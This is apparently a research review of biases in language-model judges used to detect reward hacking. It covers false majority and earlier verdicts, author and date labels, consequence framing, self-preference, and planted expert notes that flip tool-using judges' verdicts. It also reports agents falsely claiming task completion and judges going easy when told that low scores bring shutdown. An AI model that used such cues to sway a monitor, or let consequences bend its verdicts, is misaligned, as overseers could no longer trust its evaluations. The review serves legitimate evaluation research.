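Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, measured accuracy when judges were told that a majority supported the wrong answer. On one human preference dataset, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73% to 37%. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models were no more robust than others on preference data, but in their results DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model from the same family, on all four preference datasets. The average loss was about 21 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 33 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost only about 7, so differences between model families can outweigh the benefit of reasoning.

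On factual questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by only about two points on average. Reasoning can help more with these questions than with matters of taste, because the model can work out an answer and compare it with the majority's. Wang and colleagues describe reasoning in which the model first judged the answers independently, then noted the majority opinion and gradually changed its criteria to fit. Such reasoning can justify the majority opinion instead of helping the model resist it.

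"Reasoning" also means different things in these experiments. Kapetanovic and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, whereas Jayarao and colleagues switched on a mode that the model had learned in training. Kapetanovic and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1, the model that Wang and colleagues studied, as a judge, and a low prior score reduced its ratings by 0.27.

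Reasoning can change a judge's verdicts even when there is no cue, which makes it harder to compare a cue's effect with and without reasoning. Yao and colleagues found that switching the recorded decisions had an effect of 55.1 points on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without thinking and 37.5 points with it. Thinking also reduced approval without past cases from 54.4% to 25.0%, so some requests may no longer have been close calls. This could account for part of the smaller effect, rather than greater resistance to the labels.

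A better measure subtracts the verdicts that would change anyway if the judge saw the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used this measure to test judges with claims that a majority of 60% to 90% favoured the worse answer. They called a judge biased only if the 95% interval for the remaining changes lay entirely above 5 in 100 verdicts. None of the five language-model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, met this criterion. The questions came largely from the same preference datasets that Wang and colleagues used, so newer judges seem to resist false majorities better.

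Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Claimed majorities biased five of the eight. Two of those five, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 26 and 27 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, while the original Qwen model changed 6. The original writes a short explanation before its verdict, which may make it less susceptible to this bias, but the other two also differed from it in training and prompt format.

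In most tests of typed decision models, the added cues reversed low-confidence verdicts far more often than confident ones. Across those tests, the cues reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

### What this implies for judges of reward hacking

No published experiment appears to give a judge of reward hacking a false "hack" or "clean" label and measure how often its verdict changes. Two studies are relevant. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which presents a set of tasks for testing how reliable agents are, reports that putting task information into the rubric of a reward-hacking judge caused disagreement between judges. That information was not a false verdict, and the paper doesn't report a comparison without it.

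The detectors in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* could not see each other's outputs or alerts. This separation prevents one detector from influencing another but doesn't measure how large the influence would have been.

Judging by the experiments on other tasks, a false label would probably move some verdicts towards that label. The size of the shift is hard to predict, since the effects in those experiments range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points. The effect should be weakest where the transcript leaves little doubt, as when an agent copies a stored answer into its program. It should be stronger where graders have to decide whether a high score was luck or whether the user had allowed a shortcut. A judge with tools may also behave differently, because it can check the claimed verdict against the files.

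Even a modest effect would matter when one judge checks another's flags. Suppose a first judge flags 650 runs, 490 of them legitimate. If a second judge wrongly flags 5% of legitimate runs, and its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, about 25 of the 490 would stay flagged. If seeing the first verdict also reversed 10% of the second judge's correct verdicts on these runs, about 71 would stay flagged. That 10% is about the rate in the compliance cases.

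A direct test would be simple to run on transcripts that people have already labelled. The judge would read each transcript with no earlier verdict, with the verdict "hack" and with the verdict "clean". One of the two verdicts is always false, so the test would measure how often the judge switches from a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse. Repeating the runs without an earlier verdict would show how often the judge's answer changes by chance. Researchers would compare the true-positive and false-positive rates for each earlier verdict, separately for clear cases and close calls.

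## Experiments that show judges an author, a source or the consequences of a verdict

An author's name or a date gives a judge less information about a text than an earlier verdict does, but it can still change the judge's grade. To measure the effect, researchers change only the label attached to a text and count how many verdicts change. When a judge compares two answers, researchers usually label one "human" and the other "language model", then swap the labels. A judge that considers only the text should choose the same answer both times.

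### Source, date and author labels

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) used this design with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The models compared 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text had an invented label giving either its source (human, expert, language model or unknown) or its date (1950 or 2025).

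On the question pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and the other had the 1950 label, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. On the stories, GPT-4o shifted by 16 points. Gemini shifted by 16 points on the questions and 4 on the stories. Both judges favoured human authors over language models, by 16 points (GPT-4o) and 22 points (Gemini) on the stories, but only 4 and 6 points on the questions. With 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points could be due to chance.

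These are net shifts. If 40 of 100 verdicts move towards the newer text and 10 move away from it, the shift is 30 points, although 50 verdicts changed. Swapping the labels compares a favourable label with an unfavourable one, so adding a label to an unlabelled text would probably have a smaller effect.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's results for dates are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from the same runs. The table shows the shifts on stories in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

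| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

Most judges also favoured older authors. Gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction.

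### What the explanations leave out

None of the explanations in *The Silent Judge* mentioned a label. The judges justified their choices by citing qualities such as clarity or completeness, even when the label had changed the verdict.

In the later paper, Qwen mentioned the author's education in 26 of its 200 explanations for stories (13%). At least 74 of the 100 verdicts changed when the labels were swapped, so at least 48 changed without either explanation mentioning education.

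Some judges mentioned labels much more often on the factual questions. Qwen referred to education in 76% of its explanations on these questions and to dates in 57%, but its verdicts still shifted 32 points towards the newer answer. A judge may also mention a label that has little effect on its verdicts. Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, but its verdicts had a net shift of only 3 points.

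Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to look for this bias. A researcher would miss most of the affected verdicts and might suspect some that the label hadn't affected. Comparing verdicts with different labels, or with and without a label, is much more reliable.

The judges in both papers gave their verdict first and a brief explanation afterwards, so the explanation could not have affected the verdict. Reasoning that a model writes before its verdict might reveal more about what influenced it.

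### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges, including one that reasons before giving its verdict, classify 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. Some responses were harmless, some were openly harmful and others were borderline, such as a factual description of dangerous chemical reactions without safety advice.

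The judges saw either a neutral prompt or one that also stated a consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The table shows the percentage of borderline responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, that each judge called unsafe.

| Judge | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
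|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

Every judge became more lenient under every condition. The prospect of a wide release produced the largest drop, 9.8 points for DeepSeek-R1, although Gupta and colleagues had expected it to make judges stricter.

On WildGuard, the second safety benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 again flagged fewer borderline responses in all three conditions, but Qwen flagged as many as before or slightly more. The paper reports that Qwen's unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 2.5 to 3.0 points across the two benchmarks, but those averages match the HarmBench results alone. Including WildGuard reduces the drop to about one point.

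The experiment also doesn't establish that the consequences caused the leniency. Each added text began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the purpose of the evaluation, for example as a critical safety audit. The experiment didn't test an equally prominent notice that mentioned no consequences. Such a notice might have had the same effect, which would explain why good and bad consequences moved the verdicts in the same direction.

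Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments for words related to the consequences and report no matches. They conclude that the bias is not visible in the reasoning. But their search list included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should appear by chance at least once in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The detailed results also contain only about 3,460 judgments by this model in the three conditions. A fault in the search or in the recorded reasoning could explain the lack of matches, so this is weak evidence that the model never considered the consequences.

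### Structured reasoning and locked evidence

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a stricter procedure makes judges less sensitive to labels. Five small judges each made 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same document. The same language model had written both summaries, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to a traditional program that extracts sentences. Two people checked 100 pairs. One found no clear winner in 94 and the other in 92, so a tie was usually the right verdict.

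The judges used three procedures. In the first, they gave a direct verdict with a short explanation. In the second, which the paper calls structured reasoning, they first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, they wrote notes on each criterion and quoted the passages that supported them. They could not change these notes afterwards and had to base their scores and verdict on them alone.

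The table shows how often each judge chose the summary attributed to a language model. The first figure in each cell is the rate for the same summary without labels.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Structured reasoning | Locked evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% → 100% | 10% → 68% | 3.4% → 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% → 86% | 11% → 66% | 3.7% → 4.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% → 100% | 21% → 92% | 9.3% → 9.0% |
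| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% → 75% | 17% → 87% | 5.8% → 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 5.0% → 5.1% |

The labels shifted direct verdicts by 29 to 49 points, verdicts after structured reasoning by 55 to 71 points, and verdicts based on locked evidence by at most one point. These figures come from the paper's counts of verdicts. Its table of shifts instead gives 51 points rather than 46 for Gemma's direct verdicts, and 58 rather than 66 for Zephyr's verdicts after structured reasoning.

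The shift was larger with structured reasoning partly because the judges started from a different point. Judges giving direct verdicts never declared a tie, so without labels they chose the favoured summary near 50% of the time, and that rate could move by only about 50 points. With structured reasoning, they called 71% to 84% of unlabelled pairs ties, which left more room for a shift. Once the labels were visible, four of the five judges chose the favoured summary less often with structured reasoning than without it.

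Locking the evidence worked because judges kept calling most pairs ties, 82% to 94% without labels and about as many with them. Ties were sensible verdicts for these summaries, but the experiment doesn't show whether judges using this procedure would still recognise a real difference in quality, since a judge that always declared a tie would be equally unaffected by labels.

The results with swapped labels are hard to interpret. In the paper's counts, most verdicts still favoured the same summary, which would mean that the judges didn't follow the label. The counts may instead identify each summary by its displayed label, in which case the judges did follow it. A further test fits the second reading better. When judges first saw swapped labels and then learned the true ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the first two procedures and 5% to 22% with locked evidence.

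### A name in the file name

The judges in these experiments are small or fairly old. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested three newer ones, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The judges rated the writing in four documents, all written by Popov himself, from 0 to 10. Each document appeared under six file names, such as "Document_from_Claude.md" and "Document_from_Sergey.md", and each judge rated every combination of document and file name 152 times.

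On average the effects were small, no more than about 2% of the scale. Compared with a neutral file name or "Sergey", the name of a language model lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, but raised Claude's by 0.12. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with blog posts, in which quality ratings shifted by up to 12 percentage points and votes by up to 50. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier experiment used different models and put the supposed author's name directly in the request to the judge.

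Popov's averages hide larger effects on individual documents. Claude scored a book extract 0.56 points lower when the file name mentioned Claude than when it mentioned a rival model, but scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher. Across all four documents, the average difference was only −0.10, which makes the name seem unimportant even though it could decide a borderline case.

Popov repeated the test with 90 texts written by language models, and divided the variation caused by labels into a persistent part, which was the same for every text, and a text-specific part. The persistent part accounted for 64% of the variation for GPT, 63% for Gemini and 18% for Claude. The text-specific part was therefore larger only for Claude in this test, although Popov describes text-specific bias as frequently stronger than persistent bias.

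The effect may also depend on how the judge receives the file name. Popov's main experiments included it in the prompt. In a small additional test on the exam answer, putting "Claude" in the file name raised the average score Claude gave from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was in the prompt. When Claude opened an uploaded file instead, the same change lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49.

### Favouring a related model without seeing its name

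In the second experiment, GPT and Gemini also favoured their own model families when the texts had neutral file names that didn't identify a family. After allowing for how strict each judge is and how well each model writes in general, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected, and Gemini scored its family's texts 0.55 points higher. Claude scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower. Naming the judge's own family instead of a rival on these texts had a smaller effect, raising the score by 0.02 points for GPT and Claude and 0.16 for Gemini.

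A judge can even favour a model from another company if that model learned from the judge's output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

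The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's rate is 20% above it. The same calculation is done for Gemini and its own student, and the score is the average of the two results.

When the students were copies of Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama could still have been biased, because the score compares judges with each other and would miss any bias they shared.

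For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the connection between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers became weaker.

| Source of the student's training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---:|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

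The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers when asked. They were right on 41% to 53% of single answers, where guessing would give about 50%. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of their origin. Rewriting the answers in a different style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

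Hiding an agent's name therefore can't remove this kind of favouritism. Paraphrasing may not reliably remove it either. Li, Sun and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons to measure how much more often GPT-4's mistakes favoured a related model than an unrelated one. Paraphrasing raised this measure slightly, from 17.8 to 18.7. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3.

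*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling judges whether a text was their own or another model's changed their scores. It leaves open whether hiding this information reliably removes the bias across tasks.

### Which labels a judge of reward hacking might see

None of these experiments asked a judge whether an agent had cheated. Most of the tasks involved answering questions or writing. Li, Sun and colleagues also included programming questions, and found more favouritism in programming and writing than in mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

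Published descriptions of reward-hacking evaluations rarely list the judge's full input, so it is hard to tell which of these labels occur in practice. The unspecified metadata in *BAITBENCH* might have included the agent's name, but removing that field would not hide the name if it also appeared in a file path or in the agent's messages. Dates can appear in command logs, but labels for an author's age or education have no obvious equivalent in an agent's transcript.

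A judge could learn the consequences of its verdict from its instructions. For example, if the rubric included METR's usual rule of counting detected cheating as failure, the judge could infer that flagging a run lowers the model's measured ability. The judge doesn't need this information to decide whether the agent cheated.

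## Judges that can check the evidence but are told a verdict

Unlike a judge that only reads a transcript, a judge with tools can check an earlier verdict against the agent's work. It can run the tests itself, query the database or open the files the agent changed. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as one that builds its verdict by making explicit checks and using their results. Those results ought to protect the judge from the anchoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues found in judges without tools.

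Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether they do. Four judges graded about 980 agent runs from five datasets. Three come from the AJ-Bench benchmark and cover tasks on databases (Postgres), file systems (Filesystem) and web research (Deep Search). The other two are SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents fix software bugs, and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The reference labels came from each dataset's deterministic check of whether the agent completed its task.

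Each judge first graded every run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then graded the run three more times with a one-sentence note added to its system prompt, the instructions that come before the task. In the note, the researchers claimed that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently found either that the agent had met every requirement or that it had left some unmet. They always chose the claim that contradicted the judge's verdict, so the note was false when the judge had been right and true when the judge had been wrong.

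The harmful flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong when the judge saw the note. The last column pools the runs from all five datasets.

| Judge | Postgres | Filesystem | Deep Search | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench-Verified | All runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 28% |
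| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 11% |

Brown and colleagues summarise the result as "up to 40%", which matches Opus's average over the five datasets. (They sometimes call this judge Opus 4.6.) Individual results range from 3% to 77%, though the 77% comes from only 47 runs.

The judges were about equally accurate without the note, at 70.5% to 76.3%, so their different flip rates mostly reflect how susceptible they were to it. Opus was the most accurate without notes. If notes were added only to the runs it had judged correctly, its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges.

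Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may resist the note better when they can settle the question by running tests, as on SWE-Bench-Verified. The results for Sonnet and Qwen fit this, but GPT-OSS did worse there than on three of the other datasets, and Opus did about as badly there as on any other dataset. Sonnet's 3% may have another cause, because Sonnet itself produced the runs on SWE-Bench-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

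Some of the flips would probably have happened without a note, and the experiment didn't measure how many. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a particular run, the majority of three fresh verdicts will be wrong about 10% of the time. These chance flips matter most for the weakest note Brown and colleagues tried, a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the run. With that note, 8% of correct verdicts flipped, compared with 26% for the expert's note.

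The judges in this experiment decided whether the agent had completed its task, not whether it had hacked the reward. An agent that fools a dataset's check would count as successful here, so the results don't carry over directly to judging reward hacking. But the setup resembles one in which a judge of reward hacking can inspect the files and also sees another grader's flag.

### What made the note stronger

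To find out which features of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 138 failed runs and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, depending on the dataset. Sonnet marked each kind as present or absent, with and without a note saying that all of them were present. The effect is the percentage of errors initially marked absent that Sonnet marked present after seeing the note.

| What varied | Effect of each version |
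|---|---|
| Claim or request | Asserting the errors: 46% to 65%; asking the judge to check for them: 22% to 24% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert: 80%; reviewer: 69%; no source: 62%; automated checker: 54%; earlier language-model judge: 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely": 62%; "likely": 41%; "appearing to": 35%; "possibly": 22% |
| Position | System prompt: 77%; message after the transcript: 66%; inside the transcript: 34% to 43% |

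A confident assertion from an expert, placed in the judge's instructions, therefore had the most influence. These figures don't measure accuracy, because no reference labels exist for the errors. Some of the extra errors Sonnet marked when asked to check may be real.

The ranking of sources agrees with *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), which found that models give human experts more weight than other language models. The earlier verdict in an automated evaluation usually comes from another model, so the main experiment may overstate how much that verdict influences the judge. Still, Sonnet marked 38% of the remaining errors on the word of another language-model judge. The note giving that judge's verdict was also worded slightly differently from the others.

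On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success did.

| Dataset | Correct "pass" verdicts turned to "fail" | Correct "fail" verdicts turned to "pass" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Postgres | 61% | 34% |
| Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
| Deep Search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 21% | 36% |

Brown and colleagues suggest that the passing tests in the SWE-Bench-Verified transcripts made it harder to persuade a judge to fail good work. If accusations of cheating affect judges the way claims of failure do, a mistaken "hack" flag would do more damage than a mistaken "clean" one.

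Judges also encounter unfounded claims of success that no researcher planted. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that say they finished a task when the state of the system shows they didn't. It finds that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Blinding can't easily remove such a claim because the agent's final report is part of the transcript. A judge of reward hacking may also need that report to decide whether the agent was honest with the user.

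### Three ways of reaching the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types by comparing each judge's work with and without the note.

In over-trust, the judge runs much the same checks as it would without the note and reaches the correct conclusion, but then changes its verdict to match the note. One agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, Sonnet confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it again confirmed this and wrote that the database evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the run because the expert had said so.

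In hallucination, the judge makes up a fact or requirement that supports the note. In one case, an agent had sorted nine files into folders by size, and the judge found all nine in the right place. The judge then decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real check would be run elsewhere, but the backup folder was the one being evaluated.

In under-investigation, the judge stops at the first evidence that fits the note. One agent had to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees but built its own table of 12 invented employees instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When told the work was complete, it stopped after 11 calls and scored it 95.

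Three language models classified the flips by majority vote. They attributed 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's to over-trust. The flips of the two open-weight judges were spread more evenly across the three types. These shares include verdicts on matters such as overall quality, for which no deterministic check exists.

The share of each type depends on whether models or people classify the flips. On task success, where a deterministic check exists, the models classified 46% of all four judges' flips as over-trust and 33% as hallucination. Three people labelled 97 of these flips without seeing the models' answers. By majority vote, they classified 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. They agreed with each other reasonably well (pairwise kappa 0.57 to 0.70), so over-trust is probably the main type even where the models classified flips as hallucination.

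A judge with tools over-trusts when it carries out the checks but doesn't use the results. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found the same separation between checking an answer and using the result in twelve open-weight models. They asked the models to check a proposed answer in one trial and to solve the problem with that answer in view in another. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

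More checking may not help. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the two Claude judges changed their verdicts more often in runs where they took more turns, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. For the open-weight judges, the correlation was negative. The researchers conclude that asking the Claude judges to investigate harder won't fix the problem, but the correlation only weakly supports this. The researchers did not set the number of turns, and a judge probably takes more turns on difficult runs, where it is also easier to sway.

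### Remedies

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet. The first, the guard instruction, is one line in the system prompt that warns that any earlier review may be unreliable and tells the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The second, the learned rules, is a page of advice that a model wrote from the judge's past runs, including a warning that an expert's sign-off is not evidence. The third makes the judge cite an observed fact for every requirement. The fourth adds a second pass, without tools, that overturns any "fail" verdict that doesn't cite a specific failure.

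| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% |
| Learned rules | 8% | 13% |
| Evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass on "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The rates for helpful flips are shares of the verdicts that were initially wrong. The rates without a remedy differ somewhat from Sonnet's pooled rates in the main experiment (11% and 33%), so they may come from different runs or a different way of averaging.

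Demanding evidence did little to prevent harmful flips, which makes sense if the judge usually has the evidence and overrides it. The second pass reviews only "fail" verdicts, so it can't help when the note is a false claim of success.

The guard instruction worked best and cost nothing. It removed 72% of the harmful flips, from correct verdicts to wrong ones, and 60% of the helpful flips, from wrong to correct. Brown and colleagues object that it removed more helpful flips than harmful ones, which is true in percentage points, since helpful flips fell by 18 and harmful ones by 13. But correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones, so there are more chances for harmful flips. If a judge is right on 750 of 1,000 runs and sees a note contradicting its verdict on each, the instruction would prevent about 98 harmful flips and 45 helpful ones.

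These results probably overstate how well a guard instruction would work in practice, because the researchers wrote theirs knowing that the misleading cue would be an earlier verdict. An instruction written without that knowledge might not cover the cue that appears.

A more drastic remedy is to take the final decision away from the model. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), language models propose claims to check, carry out the checks and review the evidence, but fixed code computes every verdict. This would prevent the reversal in the database example if the code counted the 200 confirmed records as a pass. A false note could still influence which claims the models propose or how they review the evidence.

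### Whether to calibrate the judge or blind it

Brown and colleagues argue against hiding earlier verdicts from judges to prevent bias. They want judges to give an earlier verdict credit only when their own investigation confirms it, which they call "calibration, not censorship". Their main evidence is that judges sometimes did better work with the note. In one case, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, and the page with the list was blocked. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the run. With a note that requirements were unmet, it found an archived copy of the page, saw the film wasn't on the list and correctly failed the run.

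The researchers attribute 33% of the helpful flips to new checks, 38% to a different reading of the same evidence and 29% to over-trust in a note that happened to be right. If a note corrects 30% of wrong verdicts and a third of those corrections rest on new evidence, only about one wrong verdict in ten is corrected for a good reason.

A prompt can also request such a check without giving a verdict. Asking the judge to check for certain errors had less than half the effect of the plainest assertion that they were present. That test had no reference labels, so it is unknown whether requests preserve the useful corrections.

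How much a calibrated judge should defer to an earlier verdict depends on how reliable that verdict is. By Bayes' rule, if the two verdicts rest on independent evidence, a contrary verdict from a source with accuracy q divides the judge's odds of being right by q / (1 − q). Suppose a judge is 95% sure that a run is legitimate, which is odds of 19 to 1. A contrary verdict from a source that is right 80% of the time lowers the odds to 4.75 to 1, or 83%, so the judge should keep its verdict. If the source is right 99% of the time, the judge's confidence should fall to 16%, and it should switch.

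This makes over-trust harder to criticize than the examples suggest. Brown and colleagues didn't state in their note how often the expert was right, and a judge that is right about 75% of the time has some reason to defer to a confident expert. The database case is clearer, because a judge that is 99% sure should defer only to a source that is right more than 99% of the time.

Models don't yet seem able to make this adjustment. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models four-option multiple-choice questions, with a hint from a source whose accuracy was stated. At 25% accuracy, a hint is no better than a random guess, and below that it is evidence against the suggested answer. Both models still moved towards the suggested answer, even when the stated accuracy was zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the logarithm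 of the suggested answer's odds by 5.89. It increased by 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B. Larger models may do better, but the study did not test any.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested larger models on a task closer to grading. Judges had to notice when an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. They saw summaries of both standards, and in some conditions they also saw a line from a record of replacements. In 24 cases, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

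| Judge | Documents only | Documents and faulty record |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors that the record had led it to miss. But the warning also brought back the false alarms that judges had raised when they saw only the documents. These involved older standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced. A well-calibrated judge would have used the record to avoid these false alarms while still catching the errors the record missed. The judges seem instead to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents.

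The main argument for blinding applies even to a perfectly calibrated judge. If researchers use a second judge to find the first judge's mistakes, the second verdict must not depend on the first. Song (2026) states the general principle in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that verification is only as useful as it is independent of what produced the output. A calibrated judge would rightly lean towards a reliable first verdict, so it would repeat some of the first judge's mistakes and inflate the agreement between them.

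*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) applied this principle to a human checker. To estimate how many incorrect claims the study's automatic verifier had accepted, a clinical expert reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. If the expert had known that the verifier had accepted them all, the estimate could have been too low.

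Song's direct evidence only weakly supports the principle of independent review. In an earlier pilot, later reviewers who could see earlier conclusions only confirmed them, but Song does not rely on this pilot, noting that its report has not been peer reviewed. In Song's main data, a model that reviewed work in a fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than one that reviewed it in the session that had produced it, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit of adding a different model as a reviewer is clearer. One review by the same model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of 150 planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. However, the different model may simply have been a better reviewer, since the combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model.

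An earlier verdict may still help a judge that makes the final decision, so the two positions conflict less once the judge's role is clear. Researchers can get both an independent check and a better-informed decision by recording the judge's verdict before showing it the earlier one, then letting it revise. Neither position justifies hiding evidence, which Kumar and colleagues found harmful with a second family of judges too.

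### When showing the earlier verdict pays off

The rates Brown and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of when an earlier verdict helps a judge that makes the final decision. The estimate is illustrative and doesn't predict the results of any real evaluation. It assumes that the judge is right on a share a of runs when working alone, that the earlier verdict is right on a share q, and that their errors are unrelated. It also assumes that the judge never changes its mind when the earlier verdict agrees with it.

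The earlier verdict can then help only when the judge is wrong and the earlier verdict is right, which happens on a share (1 − a)q of runs. The judge corrects 30% of these. It can do harm only when the judge is right and the earlier verdict is wrong, on a share a(1 − q), and 18% of these become wrong. So:

change in accuracy = 0.30(1 − a)q − 0.18a(1 − q)

The table shows this calculation for a judge that is right 90% of the time, then repeats it with the rates for the guard instruction, 12% and 5%.

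| Accuracy of earlier verdict | Guard instruction | Corrected, per 1,000 runs | Spoiled, per 1,000 runs | Change in accuracy, points |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | no | 24.0 | 32.4 | −0.8 |
| 90% | no | 27.0 | 16.2 | +1.1 |
| 80% | yes | 9.6 | 9.0 | +0.1 |
| 90% | yes | 10.8 | 4.5 | +0.6 |

Without the guard instruction, the earlier verdict has to be right more than 84% of the time to help this judge. For a judge that is right only 75% of the time, 64% is enough. Kawada and Kellis derive a general form of this threshold, which they call a reliability frontier:

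required accuracy = (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

G is the judge's accuracy without a suggestion, P⁺ is its accuracy when it sees a correct suggestion, and P⁻ is its accuracy when it sees a wrong one. In the experiments, the same suggestions helped weak models and harmed strong ones.

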